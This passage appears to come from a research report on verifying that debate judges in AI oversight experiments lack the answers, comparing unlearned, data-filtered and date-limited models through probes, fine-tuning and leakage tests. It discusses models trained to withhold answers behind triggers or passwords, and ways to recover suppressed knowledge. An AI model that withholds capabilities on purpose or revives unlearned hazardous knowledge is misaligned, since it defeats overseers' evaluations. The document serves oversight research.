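4. Average these differences over all the questions. The result is the recognition direction, *w*.
5. On a new question, multiply each option's activations by *w*, number by number, and add up the products. The option with the highest total is the one that the model appears to recognize.

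If K is the set of known questions, the direction is

w = (1/|K|) Σ (x_correct − mean of x_wrong),

where the sum runs over the questions in K, and the score of option *j* is r_j = x_j · w.

Suppose activations had only two numbers. On one known question, the right option has (3, 1) and the wrong ones average (1, 1), a difference of (2, 0). On another, the difference is (1, 1). The recognition direction is the average of these differences, (1.5, 0.5). If the activations for the Tarnsund options are (2, 1) for corrosion, (1, 2) for the crack, (1, 1) for the ship and (0, 2) for the lack of money, their dot products with this direction are 3.5, 2.5, 2.0 and 1.0. Corrosion scores highest, so the probe picks it regardless of the judge's answer.

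Dingeto ran this probe on several versions of Gemma 2 9B that withheld answers, and on one that was unlearned with RMU. Recognition is the share of questions on which the probe picks the right option, with chance at 0.25.

| Model | Recognition of the tested answers | Recognition on questions the model does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer wrongly unless it sees a trigger | 0.85 | 0.30 |
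| Password-locked | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
| Before RMU | 0.85 | – |
| After RMU | 0.39 | 0.35 |

When a model withheld an answer, the probe usually still found it. The probe was less successful with a model trained to imitate a weaker one, where recognition of the withheld answers was 0.63. After RMU, recognition was about the same as for questions the model had never been able to answer. An equivalence test, which checks that a difference is small and not merely undetected, supported this.

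The comparison level of 0.35 is above chance. Dingeto's rotation rule is so strict that the comparison group includes questions on which the model has partial knowledge. Shortcuts in the wording of the options may also have raised the score. A recognition score of 0.39 therefore doesn't show that no knowledge remained. A model never trained on the facts would be a better comparison than the same model on hard questions.

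The unlearning also affected subjects it did not target. In a run that targeted only cybersecurity, recognition fell to 0.34 in that subject, but also from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry. Dingeto emphasizes that biology and chemistry stayed readable, but losses of this size would still be a concern for a debate judge.

### Recognizing the subject

A different method measures whether a model is familiar with a subject, without using any answers. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, compare a question with an anonymized version of itself. For Tarnsund, the pair might be "Why did the Tarnsund harbour bridge close?" and the same question about Velmund, a name with no history. Much of what the model computes about grammar and about bridges in general should be the same for both, so subtracting one from the other should leave mostly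 what the name Tarnsund contributes. For question *i* with *m* anonymized versions, the difference is

Δv_i = h(question i) − (1/m) Σ h(anonymized version),

where *h* is the average of the activations over the tokens of the text.

Peleg and colleagues predicted that these differences would point in similar directions for a familiar subject and scatter for an unfamiliar one. They call the scatter activation fragmentation. One of their measures splits the questions into batches, averages the differences in each batch and scales each average to length 1. It then takes the mean squared distance between these averages, which is

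D = 2 − 2c,

where *c* is their average cosine similarity. If all the averages point the same way, D is 0. If they are at right angles to each other, it is 2.

The researchers tested ten models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 96 questions about Harry Potter and 100 about invented authors from TOFU, who could not have appeared in any model's training data. D was lower for Harry Potter in all ten models, by an average of 1.2 on the scale from 0 to 2. The researchers calculated each measure at the layer where it best separated the two groups, and they acknowledge that the separation would have been smaller if they had chosen the layer without knowing which group was which. The groups were still in the right order when they used a fixed layer at 80% of the model's depth.

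The Harry Potter and TOFU questions also differ in more than familiarity. The Harry Potter questions are about one fictional world with a recurring cast, while the TOFU questions are about several unrelated people. Repeatedly replacing the same few names could produce similar differences even in a model that had never heard of them. Peleg and colleagues also ran the comparison with *Star Wars*, but again used TOFU as the unfamiliar case. An invented series of novels with a single hero would be a stronger control.

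Even a perfect measure of familiarity would not show whether a judge knows the answers. A model may have read a lot about the Tarnsund bridge, including its designer, length and traffic, but nothing about the closure. Its activations would then differ consistently between Tarnsund and Velmund, although it could only guess why the bridge closed. Such a model could be a good debate judge, because it knows the background but not the answer. Low fragmentation is therefore a reason to investigate a judge further, but not to reject it.

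Peleg and colleagues also asked whether fragmentation (more scattered activations) after unlearning predicts how much knowledge an attack can recover. They applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects, then tried several attacks. More scatter went with less recovery by solved examples in the prompt (a rank correlation of −0.51). But by related measures, more scatter went with more recovery by an automatically optimized string (+0.45) and by changes to the activations (+0.48). Because the correlation changes direction with the attack and the measure, scattered activations can't count as a general sign of safety. The correlation for solved examples would matter most for a debate judge, since a debate also works through the prompt. However, solved examples recovered almost nothing on average after any of the unlearning methods, so this correlation reflects differences between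 very small effects.

### What else can raise a probe's score

A linear probe on 4,096 numbers has 4,096 weights. If researchers fit it on fewer questions than that, it can nearly always match any set of labels, including random ones, so its score on those questions is very little evidence of what the model knows. On one of Dingeto's models, a probe scored 0.681 on the questions used to fit it and 0.367 on separate ones. The separate questions must also test different facts, not just reword the same ones. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) taught models the birth cities of invented people in several phrasings, and kept every sentence about a person out of the fitting data when testing the probe on that person. Otherwise, the probe could have learned which name went with which city and scored well without relying on the model's knowledge.

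A probe can also learn the task from its own training data. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) gives an example from a network that sorts pictures into ten classes. A probe fitted on labeled pictures from all ten classes identified the class to be forgotten 98.2% of the time in the original network, and 45.1% of the time in a network that had never seen that class. Chance was 10%. The probe apparently learned much of the missing class by itself, using what the second network had learned from other pictures. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) likewise found that probes score well above zero on models never exposed to the forgotten data.

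For the picture classifier, a score of about 45% after unlearning would be a sign of success, though it would look like a failure without the comparison. According to *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a probe's accuracy gives a lower limit on the information in the activations only if researchers compare it with a suitable null result. For a debate judge, the most useful null result comes from fitting the same kind of probe on a model that was never exposed to the facts.

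Another precaution is to fit the probe on subjects the judge is meant to keep. A probe fitted on history and law cannot learn the causes of bridge closures from its training questions. Dingeto found that a recognition direction fitted on general exam questions from MMLU picked the right answer on WMDP questions about 80% of the time, and that ten known questions were enough to find a usable direction. But unlearning may change the activations for the target subject so much that a direction fitted on other subjects no longer works there. Experimenters should therefore try fitting probes both on the target subject and on subjects the judge keeps.

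Some of what a probe detects may be visible in the text itself. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness better than probes did. For one model, the AUC was 0.947 from the text features and 0.818 from the activations. Many of the wrong conclusions were obvious fragments. With multiple-choice questions, a probe may similarly track the length of the options. Fitting a classifier on the text alone shows how well such features predict correctness.

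### Features that are merely prominent

Some researchers have tried to avoid labels altogether, since nobody has labels for what a model knows. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). The researchers write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and fit a probe that gives each version a probability of being true. If these are p⁺ and p⁻, the fitting minimizes

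(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is zero when either probability is zero. A probe that tracks the truth with full confidence meets both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions meets the CCS conditions equally well. In one experiment on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the researchers added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. A probe that gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every banana prompt, and the reverse for every shed prompt, makes both parts of the formula zero, so it scores perfectly while ignoring the reviews. In practice, many CCS probes learned to distinguish the two words, and accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. In another experiment,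 each prompt contained the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the reviewer's.

A debate transcript is full of stated opinions, so a probe trained without labels on a judge that has just read one might detect what the last debater claimed. Fitting the probe on known answers reduces this risk, and so does comparing options within the same question, as Dingeto's probe does. Labels don't remove the risk, because a prominent feature can correlate with the right answer in the fitting data. Experimenters can test for this by adding irrelevant words or random opinions to the prompts. If the probe's scores change with the additions, it is not measuring knowledge.

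Picking the best-scoring layer can also inflate the score. Knowledge is often readable only at some layers, so researchers try many, and the best result is partly luck, as it is when they pick the best of many prompts or retraining runs. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, recognition of withheld answers peaked in the middle layers. Near the input and output, it was close to the level for questions whose answers the model didn't know.

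The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of questions and measure the score on another. When Dingeto did this using cross-validation, recognition after RMU was 0.30 instead of 0.39, below the 0.34 level for unknown questions. Dingeto also shuffled the answer labels many times, repeating the whole search for the best layer each time. About 9% of the shuffled runs did as well as the real labels, so the result after RMU was compatible with chance.

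These controls address accidental measurement errors in models not trained to evade probes, but a model trained against a probe can defeat it.

### The conflict over RMU

Three kinds of evidence about RMU appear to disagree. After RMU, Dingeto's probe detects no more recognition than it does for unknown questions. Peleg and colleagues report that RMU changes fragmentation more than methods that act mainly on the output do, but does not erase the pattern typical of a known subject. Fine-tuning on related facts restores most of the answers. These results came from different models and questions, which could have explained the disagreement.

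Kaleem ran several checks on the same small models, after testing the checks on cases with a known outcome. One version of each model had learned the birth cities of 108 invented people. A second had never learned the 48 of these cities that the first would have to forget. The third was a frozen-layer control like Deeb and Roger's. Only the upper layers of the trained model could change to suppress the 48 cities, so the lower layers certainly still held the facts.

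Questions alone could not distinguish the third version from the one that had never learned the cities (AUCs between 0.51 and 0.58), but probes distinguished them well. Kaleem then applied the same checks to models unlearned with RMU and NPO. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing each Qwen3-0.6B model from the one never taught the cities, so 0.5 means the check found no difference.

| Model | Probe at the last layer | Logit lens, middle layers | Gain from retraining |
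|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed, with frozen lower layers | 0.83–0.88 | 0.88–0.99 | 0.65–0.80 (including GPT-2) |
| RMU | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| NPO | 0.57–0.62 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.58–0.61 |

The logit lens applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer, which shows how likely the right city would be if processing stopped at that layer. Kaleem ran a held-out-facts test on the forgotten people for the last column.

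After RMU, the probe at the last layer detected nothing, the logit lens showed a partial trace, and the model relearned facts during retraining much faster than the never-taught model learned them. The checks therefore still disagree when applied to a single model, most likely because they measure different things.

How RMU works suggests why. According to Shkabrii and colleagues, it pushes the activations for all forgotten texts toward the same random vector. Dingeto's probe depends on a difference between the right option and the wrong ones. If the activations for corrosion, the crack, the ship and the lack of money all end up near one point, the probe has almost no difference to measure. But the weights that produced the difference may be largely intact. In Kaleem's model, RMU changed parts of only three of the 28 layers. The earlier layers worked exactly as before, and the later layers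 kept their weights but received altered input. Fine-tuning could restore many answers by undoing the push, without teaching the facts again. Standard RMU also acts largely along the dominant directions that Xiao and colleagues identified as the easiest to reverse.

The fragmentation result needs a different explanation because it concerns familiarity with a subject. A model may still respond to Harry Potter as a familiar name when it can no longer retrieve particular answers, so this result is the weakest of the three pieces of evidence that the answers remain. The retraining result is the strongest, because the model has to produce answers that the retraining data did not contain.

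Kaleem's experiment used models with at most 0.6 billion parameters and facts that were each a single word. RMU barely reached the required level of forgetting on Qwen3 and never reached it on GPT-2. Despite these limits, the finding agrees with the retraining results on much larger models. Experimenters should therefore assume that standard RMU has only suppressed a judge's knowledge until retraining fails to recover it, however little a probe finds.

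Kaleem also proposes a check that needs only output probabilities. Every unlearned model in the study gave the right city a lower probability than the never-taught model did. On Qwen3, the average log probability was −11.4 in the never-taught model and about 8 lower after RMU. This gap is good evidence that someone has interfered with the model, but it doesn't prove that the model can still identify the right city. Unlearning might have made all city names less likely after those people's names. To find out, experimenters would have to check whether the right city's probability fell further than those of the wrong cities.

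### When a probe finds nothing

A probe's failure is informative only if the same probe works where the knowledge is present. Experimenters can check this by running the probe on the original model with the target questions, and on the unlearned judge with questions about subjects it was meant to keep. Dingeto's analysis of RMU included a positive control of this kind, on which the probe scored 0.751. Without it, the low score for the forgotten subject could have meant that unlearning had stopped the probe from working.

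If both controls succeed and the judge scores no higher than a never-taught model, experimenters may conclude that this kind of readout found no sign of the answers at the layers and with the prompts they tested. This result makes it less likely that the judge computes the right answer to the plain question but fails to give it. Dingeto's probe can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge that was never there, but either kind of judge would be suitable for an oversight experiment.

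The result applies only to the question as the judge read it, and a debate transcript may still revive the judge's knowledge of the answer. To check for this, experimenters can have the judge and a model that was never taught the answer read the neutral text about bridges prepared for the prompt tests, then run the probe again on both. If recognition rises only in the judge, that would suggest the text revived a memory. Running the probe after the full transcript would be harder to interpret, because the debaters state the answer there.

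A linear probe can also miss knowledge encoded in a more complicated form. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) describes models that fail multiple-choice questions even though a stronger readout can recover the answers from their activations. For each layer, the researchers train a copy of the model's own decoder to write out the forgotten answers, then test it on held-out questions. This readout can find more than a linear probe can, but it also has more capacity to learn the task, so the comparison with a never-taught model matters even more. It also resembles the held-out-facts test, so a success may show only that the answers can be recovered with training, not that the judge could use them without it.

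Reading a model's activations cannot establish that its weights lack the relevant knowledge. A probe that finds no sign of that knowledge before or after the neutral text supports the prompt tests, but experimenters who will also train the judge still need the retraining test.

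## What the checks can show for unlearned, filtered and date-limited judges

A literature search found no oversight experiment with a judge that was unlearned, filtered (by excluding training data) or date-limited (relying on a knowledge cutoff). Existing experiments limit the judge in other ways. Kenton and colleagues hid an article from the judge or used a weaker model, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also uses a weaker model. The evidence about the three kinds of judge comes from research on other problems, such as keeping dangerous knowledge out of openly released models, testing economic forecasts and studying the past. It suggests that each kind tends to have its own form of residual knowledge, so a check that works well for one can mislead for another.

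### Unlearned judges

Unlearning usually leaves suppressed knowledge in the model. Fine-tuning on related facts is the most informative check, because a little retraining may restore answers even when the judge fails direct questions and a probe detects nothing.

Unlearning can also make a judge worse at reading and reasoning. When Doshi and Stickland used LLMU to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama, the model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 65.1% to 51.2%. Its score on MT-Bench, which rates how well a model follows instructions and converses, fell from 8.07 to 5.17 out of 10. Both scores were just above the minimums the researchers had set in advance for accepting an unlearned model, which were 50% on MMLU and 5 on MT-Bench.

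They also measured perplexity on ordinary web pages. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

| Model and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning hazardous material (WMDP) | After unlearning biology in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, RMU | 7.9 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Zephyr, LLMU | 7.9 | 30,300 | 2.13 billion |
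| Llama, RMU | 13.6 | 16.5 | 38.6 |
| Llama, LLMU | 13.6 | 25.7 | 2,870 |

In all four rows, unlearning general biology did more damage than unlearning the narrower material. The general set, made up of Wikipedia articles, was also less clean because it included biographies of biologists. Still, the pattern suggests giving a judge a small, well-defined gap in its knowledge.

The model with a perplexity of two billion had met the same minimum scores on MMLU and MT-Bench. Its perplexity may exaggerate the damage, because a few tokens that are assigned almost no probability can raise the figure enormously. But a debate judge has to read pages of ordinary prose, and a multiple-choice score doesn't measure that ability well.

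Unlearning is especially likely to damage skills close to the forgotten subject. Lee and colleagues had small models forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. A method that trains the model towards evenly spread predictions left accuracy at 80% on the skills to be kept and 1.3% on the forgotten ones. RMU did worse on both, with 62% and 6.8%. Distilling the RMU model into a fresh one also gave a weaker result, which Lee and colleagues attribute to this poor starting point.

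A general test averages over dozens of subjects, so it can miss such local damage. Trial debates on subjects the judge was meant to keep should therefore include subjects closely related to the forgotten one, such as bridges in other towns for the Tarnsund judge.

### How O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data

The most detailed evidence on filtered judges comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who wanted to release models that would be hard to turn into a source of knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

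1. They had a language model read 15,231 scientific papers on the unwanted subject and list technical terms that rarely occur in general text. They kept 6,178 terms.
2. A program searched every training document for these terms. It flagged the documents with two or more, which were about 8.4% of the roughly 410 million documents in the main phase of training.
3. The strong filter removed every flagged document. The weak filter did the same in the main phase, but in a shorter final phase a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and let nearly half of them back in.
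4. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered data, and another on the unfiltered data. Each model saw 550 billion tokens.

The filtering added less than 1% to the computation required, but every new filter requires a new training run. One run took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 processors. Doshi and Stickland needed about 20 minutes on one processor to apply RMU to a finished model.

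The list of terms caught about 98% of the test documents with unwanted content. Suppose a fact appears in *n* documents and the filter catches each one independently with probability *r*. The expected number of documents left is n(1 − r), and the chance that none is left is rⁿ. With r = 0.98, a fact in 10 documents disappears completely 82% of the time, and a fact in 100 documents only 13% of the time. A fact in 500 documents will almost certainly survive, in 10 of them on average, though a model may not learn it from so few.

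Real filters miss the documents that describe the subject in unexpected words, so their misses aren't independent. O'Brien and colleagues tested the filter mostly on scientific papers and versions of them rewritten as lectures, articles or exams, so it may have caught less than 98% of the relevant forum posts or news reports.

Filtering therefore suits facts that few documents contain. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. They draw on earlier studies, which found that models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour.

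The filter also removed a lot of harmless text, but the models' general abilities barely declined. The weakly filtered model scored 44.7% on MMLU, compared with 45.7% for the unfiltered model, and did slightly better on three tests of language and common sense. By these measures, filtering harms general abilities much less than LLMU does.

### What the filtered models still knew

On the repaired version of the WMDP-Bio test, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the strongly filtered one 34.7% and the weakly filtered one 33.9%. Since guessing gives 25%, the filtered models had about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. That advantage could have come from documents the filter missed, inference from the remaining biology, or the wording of the options.

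In the final phase, the strong filter removed nearly twice as many documents as the weak one, but the model trained with it did no worse on the test. The documents that only the strong filter removed were therefore probably not the source of the remaining score. However, both models had the same filter in the main phase, so both could have been trained on documents that the list of terms missed.

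The wording of the options may account for most of the rest, since one much larger model did about as well on these questions when shown only the options. The scores are therefore compatible with almost no residual knowledge, but they can't establish that so little remains.

For a filtered judge, the most informative check is to compare its baseline accuracy on multiple-choice questions with that of an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. The unfiltered model shows how well a model of that size does when trained on the facts, and it shows this more cleanly than an off-the-shelf model can. Experimenters who have the training data can also search it for the answers. A search for exact phrases will miss paraphrases, but a single article that names the corroded cables would show that the filter missed the answer to that question.

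### Fine-tuning the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the scientific papers that the filter was designed to exclude. The filtered models were more resistant than models protected by circuit breaking in all but one of the comparisons under attack. O'Brien and colleagues say they used over ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier protections had withstood. However, this was only about 0.06% as much text as each model had seen in training, and they concede that a determined attacker could train for longer.

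Unlike in the held-out-facts test, the fine-tuning text here included papers that the test questions came from. The slow relearning is still good evidence that there was little suppressed knowledge to revive.

In a second run, which is more relevant to a judge, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles chosen without regard to biology. The filtered models' scores on the unwanted subject didn't change, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Experimenters who train a filtered judge on debates about other subjects can therefore expect its knowledge gap to last longer than an unlearned judge's, if the debates don't contain the missing facts.

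A rise in a filtered model's score may not reflect recovered memory. O'Brien and colleagues searched for small changes to the model's activations that would make it answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same changes during the test. Scores rose on multiple-choice questions but not on the version without options. The researchers suspect that the changes had made the model better at exploiting the multiple-choice format.

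In the other, they rewrote the scientific papers to make the biology false, expecting models trained on them to become even less knowledgeable. Fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores instead. The researchers suggest that familiarity with biological vocabulary helped the models find shortcuts in the tests. Some true statements may also have survived the rewriting.

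Extra practice with multiple-choice questions helped the filtered and unfiltered models only slightly, probably because both had already seen more than 28 million instruction-style documents in the final phase of training. The practice also lowered both models' scores on MMLU by two to three points and raised their scores on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, by seven to ten points. Experimenters who tune a judge for its role should therefore repeat the general tests as well as the knowledge tests.

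### Using information in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues saw it as a weakness that the filtered models could answer questions from an abstract in the prompt. Someone who wants dangerous information could connect such a model to a search engine and have it retrieve and explain the missing papers. Circuit breaking made the models worse at answering from supplied text, so the researchers recommend combining it with filtering. Even the combination failed when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

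A judge must be able to use information it first meets in the debate to choose an answer, and this same ability makes filtering an incomplete safeguard. For an oversight experiment, filtering alone is therefore preferable to filtering combined with circuit breaking.

O'Brien and colleagues' models would still probably make poor judges. They had no formal instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests and hold a conversation, because the study needed only answers to single questions. A judge has to keep track of who argued what, notice when a debater leaves an objection unanswered and give a verdict in the required form. The models also trained on sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words, and a debate with several rounds can easily be longer. They scored below 46% on MMLU, so their reasoning is probably weak too.

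Researchers could instruction-tune a filtered model, but the usual examples come from people or other models that have the excluded knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues screened the practice questions with their list of terms before using them, and it would make sense to screen the tuning examples the same way. The baseline and source-text tests should come after the tuning, since the tuned model will be the judge.

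### Stated and effective cutoffs

A date-limited judge needs neither unlearning nor filtering, but its stated cutoff doesn't reliably show what the model was trained on. For *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on every version and defined its effective cutoff as the month with the lowest perplexity, since the model's knowledge matched that version best.

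For models trained on a collection called the Pile, the effective cutoff was March 2020, the date of its copy of Wikipedia. The RedPajama models had a copy from March 2023 in their training data, yet their effective cutoff was in 2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in that data came from versions older than 2023. Recent crawls of the web contain many old pages, and programs that remove duplicates often miss copies with small differences. In another collection, the developers had excluded all pages from Wikipedia's own site, but near-copies from other sites remained, so filtering by source can also leave in text it was meant to remove.

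A model's training data may include text from after its effective cutoff, which is the date that matches most of the text. The RedPajama models had an effective cutoff of 2019, although their training data included articles from 2023. An experimenter who took 2019 as the limit and asked about an event in 2022 might be testing the model's memory.

The limit can also differ between subjects. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, searched the training data of OLMo-2, an open model, for statements and minutes of the committee that sets US interest rates. The latest they found were from 2 November 2022, a year before the developers' published cutoff. The same data may cover other subjects up to a later date.

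Asking the model for its cutoff is also unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021, while the company's stated date was July 2024. When the benchmark tested the model on dated events, its average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 at September 2023. The later score was not zero, so the model may have known some events after that date.

The safest choice is an event from after the model's release, because developers cannot have trained it on text that did not yet exist. This holds only if they have not updated the model since and it has no web access. For the Tarnsund closure of March 2025, a model released in January 2025 is a better judge than one released that summer with a stated cutoff of December 2024.

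Telling a recent model to pretend it is still 2024 is not a substitute for using a date-limited judge. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that such prompts do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally connected to the question. A judge told to forget the closure might still favour corrosion because it retains knowledge of the inspections that followed.

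### Later text in old collections

Some developers train models only on text from before a chosen date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several families of these models, including ChronoGPT, which has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, and Ranke-4B, which has cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Later text still gets into the training data, even though the cutoffs are exact in principle.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a model, on books and records published up to 1913. The model still had some knowledge of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced both to misdated documents. Their main library catalogued some journals under the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s could be dated to the nineteenth century.

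Leakage was measured by asking TypewriterLM and similar models about 1,744 historical events, some before each model's cutoff and some after it. Under the strict standard, an answer had to give the right year and correct information that was not already in the question. The relaxed standard did not require the year.

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Later events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, relaxed |
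|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, before instruction tuning | 1930 | 2.9% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| Talkie-1930, after instruction tuning | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, after instruction tuning on the larger set | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM recalled no events from after its cutoff, but this is almost no evidence that it lacks knowledge of them, because it could hardly recall earlier events that were probably in its training data. Luo and colleagues point out that a model's failure to recall later events is informative only if the model can recall events from before its cutoff. The earlier events therefore serve as a positive control.

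A model's recall of earlier events can also be used to roughly correct its score on later ones. If a model recalls a share *a* of earlier events and *b* of later ones, about b/a of the later events reached its training data, assuming that those that did were as well documented there as the earlier events. This share is 0.6/20.3, or 3%, for TypewriterLM under the relaxed standard, and 0.9/53.3, or 1.7%, for the tuned Talkie. The real shares may be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents than an ordinary one and is harder to recall. They could also be lower if some answers that met the relaxed standard were good guesses.

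Instruction tuning raised Talkie's strict recall of earlier events from 2.9% to 34.5%, and its relaxed recall of later events from three events to nine. Tuning can bring out knowledge that a model had expressed badly, so a low score before tuning is weak evidence that a date-limited or filtered judge lacks the facts.

The tuning examples can also add later knowledge, because developers often have a modern model write them. Luo and colleagues reduced this risk by taking every answer in their examples from documents up to 1913. An answer could contain only words from its source document and a short list of function words.

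These historical models would make weak judges. Talkie has 13 billion parameters but scored only 35.6% on a set of difficult school science questions, compared with 51.6% for Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of its size. TypewriterLM scored 27.9%. Modern wording accounts for some of the weakness, since TypewriterLM's score on another test rose from 36% to 40% when the researchers rewrote everyday situations in nineteenth-century prose. But *Chronologic* (2026) found that the instruction-tuned version of Talkie struggled even to fill gaps in a text. An ordinary recent model, given questions about events after its release, is likely to be a more capable judge.

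### Events that a judge could predict

A judge trained on no text about an event may still be able to guess its outcome. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter had been above or below 2%. A version of ChronoGPT whose training data ended in 2011 had an AUC of 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024. Other such models did no better than chance. Asked whether the central bank had raised or lowered interest rates, a family of models trained only on text from before each year in question scored 0.79. That score was based on only 31 rate changes, and the researchers could not identify the pattern that the models had used.

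Chance is therefore the wrong baseline for a date-limited judge, and Arunkumar and colleagues instead compare each model with models that cannot know the outcomes. On the growth questions, six of seven modern models clearly outscored one of these comparison models. For Tarnsund, the comparison could be an older model from the same developer. If the newer model does better on many such questions, it may have seen the answers, but it may also be more capable or have read legitimate clues from 2024, such as a warning about the cables.

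This requires a large set of questions. Arunkumar and colleagues also compared successive versions of one model on outcomes that fell between the versions' cutoffs, but they had only 16 to 20 questions for each pair, so the results were too uncertain to show whether the later version remembered any of those outcomes.

Researchers can compare a model's accuracy on questions from before and after its cutoff without a second model. A drop suggests that memory helped with the earlier questions, although the later ones may be harder. Finding no drop is even less informative. *Test of Time* (2025) found none in eight models from four developers, using mathematics and physics questions spread over 26 months. Models can often work out such answers, so memory may make little difference on either side of the cutoff. Questions about particular events, names and dates are a better test of whether later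 text has leaked.

### The checks compared

The next table shows what experimenters can expect from each check. Few researchers have tried probes or the held-out-facts test on filtered or date-limited models, so those entries are based partly on how the checks work with other models.

| Check | Unlearned judge | Filtered judge | Date-limited judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | Can mislead, because it misses suppressed knowledge | Most informative when compared with an identical model trained on unfiltered data | Most informative when compared with an older model and with the judge's recall of events before the cutoff |
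| Source text containing the answer | Essential, because unlearning can damage reading on the subject | Usually no problem, but a long debate is a harder test | Important for small or historical models |
| Changed prompts and solved examples | Can revive answers, depending on the unlearning method | May reveal facts from missed documents or improve guessing | May reveal leaked facts; telling the model to ignore later events is not a safeguard |
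| Fine-tuning on related facts | Most informative, with a test of general ability before and after | Useful with a never-exposed model, because familiarity with the subject can raise scores | Useful for leaked facts if the training facts give no clue to the test facts |
| Probes | Can mislead when they find nothing, as after RMU | May detect inference as well as memory | May detect a prediction as well as memory |
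| Search of the training data | Shows only that the facts were once there | Very informative, but misses paraphrases | Very informative if the data is public and the document dates are right |

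## How remaining knowledge distorts the measured benefit of oversight

Few judges will pass every check, and the knowledge they retain can distort the result. Expressed knowledge makes a protocol look less useful than it is, while suppressed knowledge makes it look more useful if the arguments revive that knowledge. A small model of debates on two-option questions shows why. The model is new and does not come from a published study, so its figures are only illustrative.

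Let *d* be the judge's accuracy after a debate on questions whose answers it did not know. A judge that knows nothing starts at 50%, so if *d* is 70%, debate raises its accuracy by 20 points, which is the gain experimenters want to measure.

### Knowledge the judge already expresses

Now suppose that the judge knows the answers to a share κ of the questions, guesses on the rest and loses none of its known answers during the debate. Then

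baseline = κ + (1 − κ)/2

final accuracy = κ + (1 − κ)d

gain = (1 − κ)(d − 1/2).

With κ = 0.2 and d = 0.7, accuracy rises from 60% to 76%. The final accuracy is six points higher than for a judge with no knowledge, but the gain is 16 points instead of 20, because the debate could not improve accuracy on the fifth of the questions whose answers the judge already knew.

Another measure is the share of the gap to perfect accuracy that debate closes:

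recovered share = (final accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline) = 2d − 1.

Here κ cancels out. The informed judge recovers 16 of 40 missing points and the uninformed judge recovers 20 of 50, so both recover 40%.

The recovered share stays constant only if debate works equally well on the questions the judge knows and those it doesn't. For example, *d* might be 0.7 because the arguments settle 40% of the questions and leave the judge guessing on the other 60%. If the judge knows half of the questions that the arguments would settle and no others, its final accuracy stays at 70%, the gain is 10 points and the recovered share is 25%. If it knows the same number of questions but they all lie outside that 40%, the recovered share is 50%. The first case seems more likely, since a well-known fact is usually easy to argue for.

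Some measures rise with expressed knowledge. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to judging protocols by accuracy, because a judge that simply believed a mostly truthful AI would score well without overseeing anything. They propose the agent score difference,

log(p when the agent argues for the truth) − log(p when it argues for the falsehood),

where *p* is the probability that the judge gives to the agent's answer. If the judge gives a truthful agent 0.8 and a lying one 0.6, the difference is 0.29. But a judge that already knows the answer might give them 0.99 and 0.05, for a difference of 2.99. If it knows a fifth of the answers, the average is 0.83, nearly three times the value for questions it doesn't know. The protocol would seem to reward honesty strongly when most of the reward came from the judge's own knowledge. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend a bounded score in practice,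 which limits the effect of such extreme cases.

### Knowledge the transcript revives

Suppressed knowledge leaves the baseline at 50%. Suppose that the transcript revives the answers to a share λ of the questions. The final accuracy is then λ + (1 − λ)d, and

gain = (d − 1/2) + λ(1 − d).

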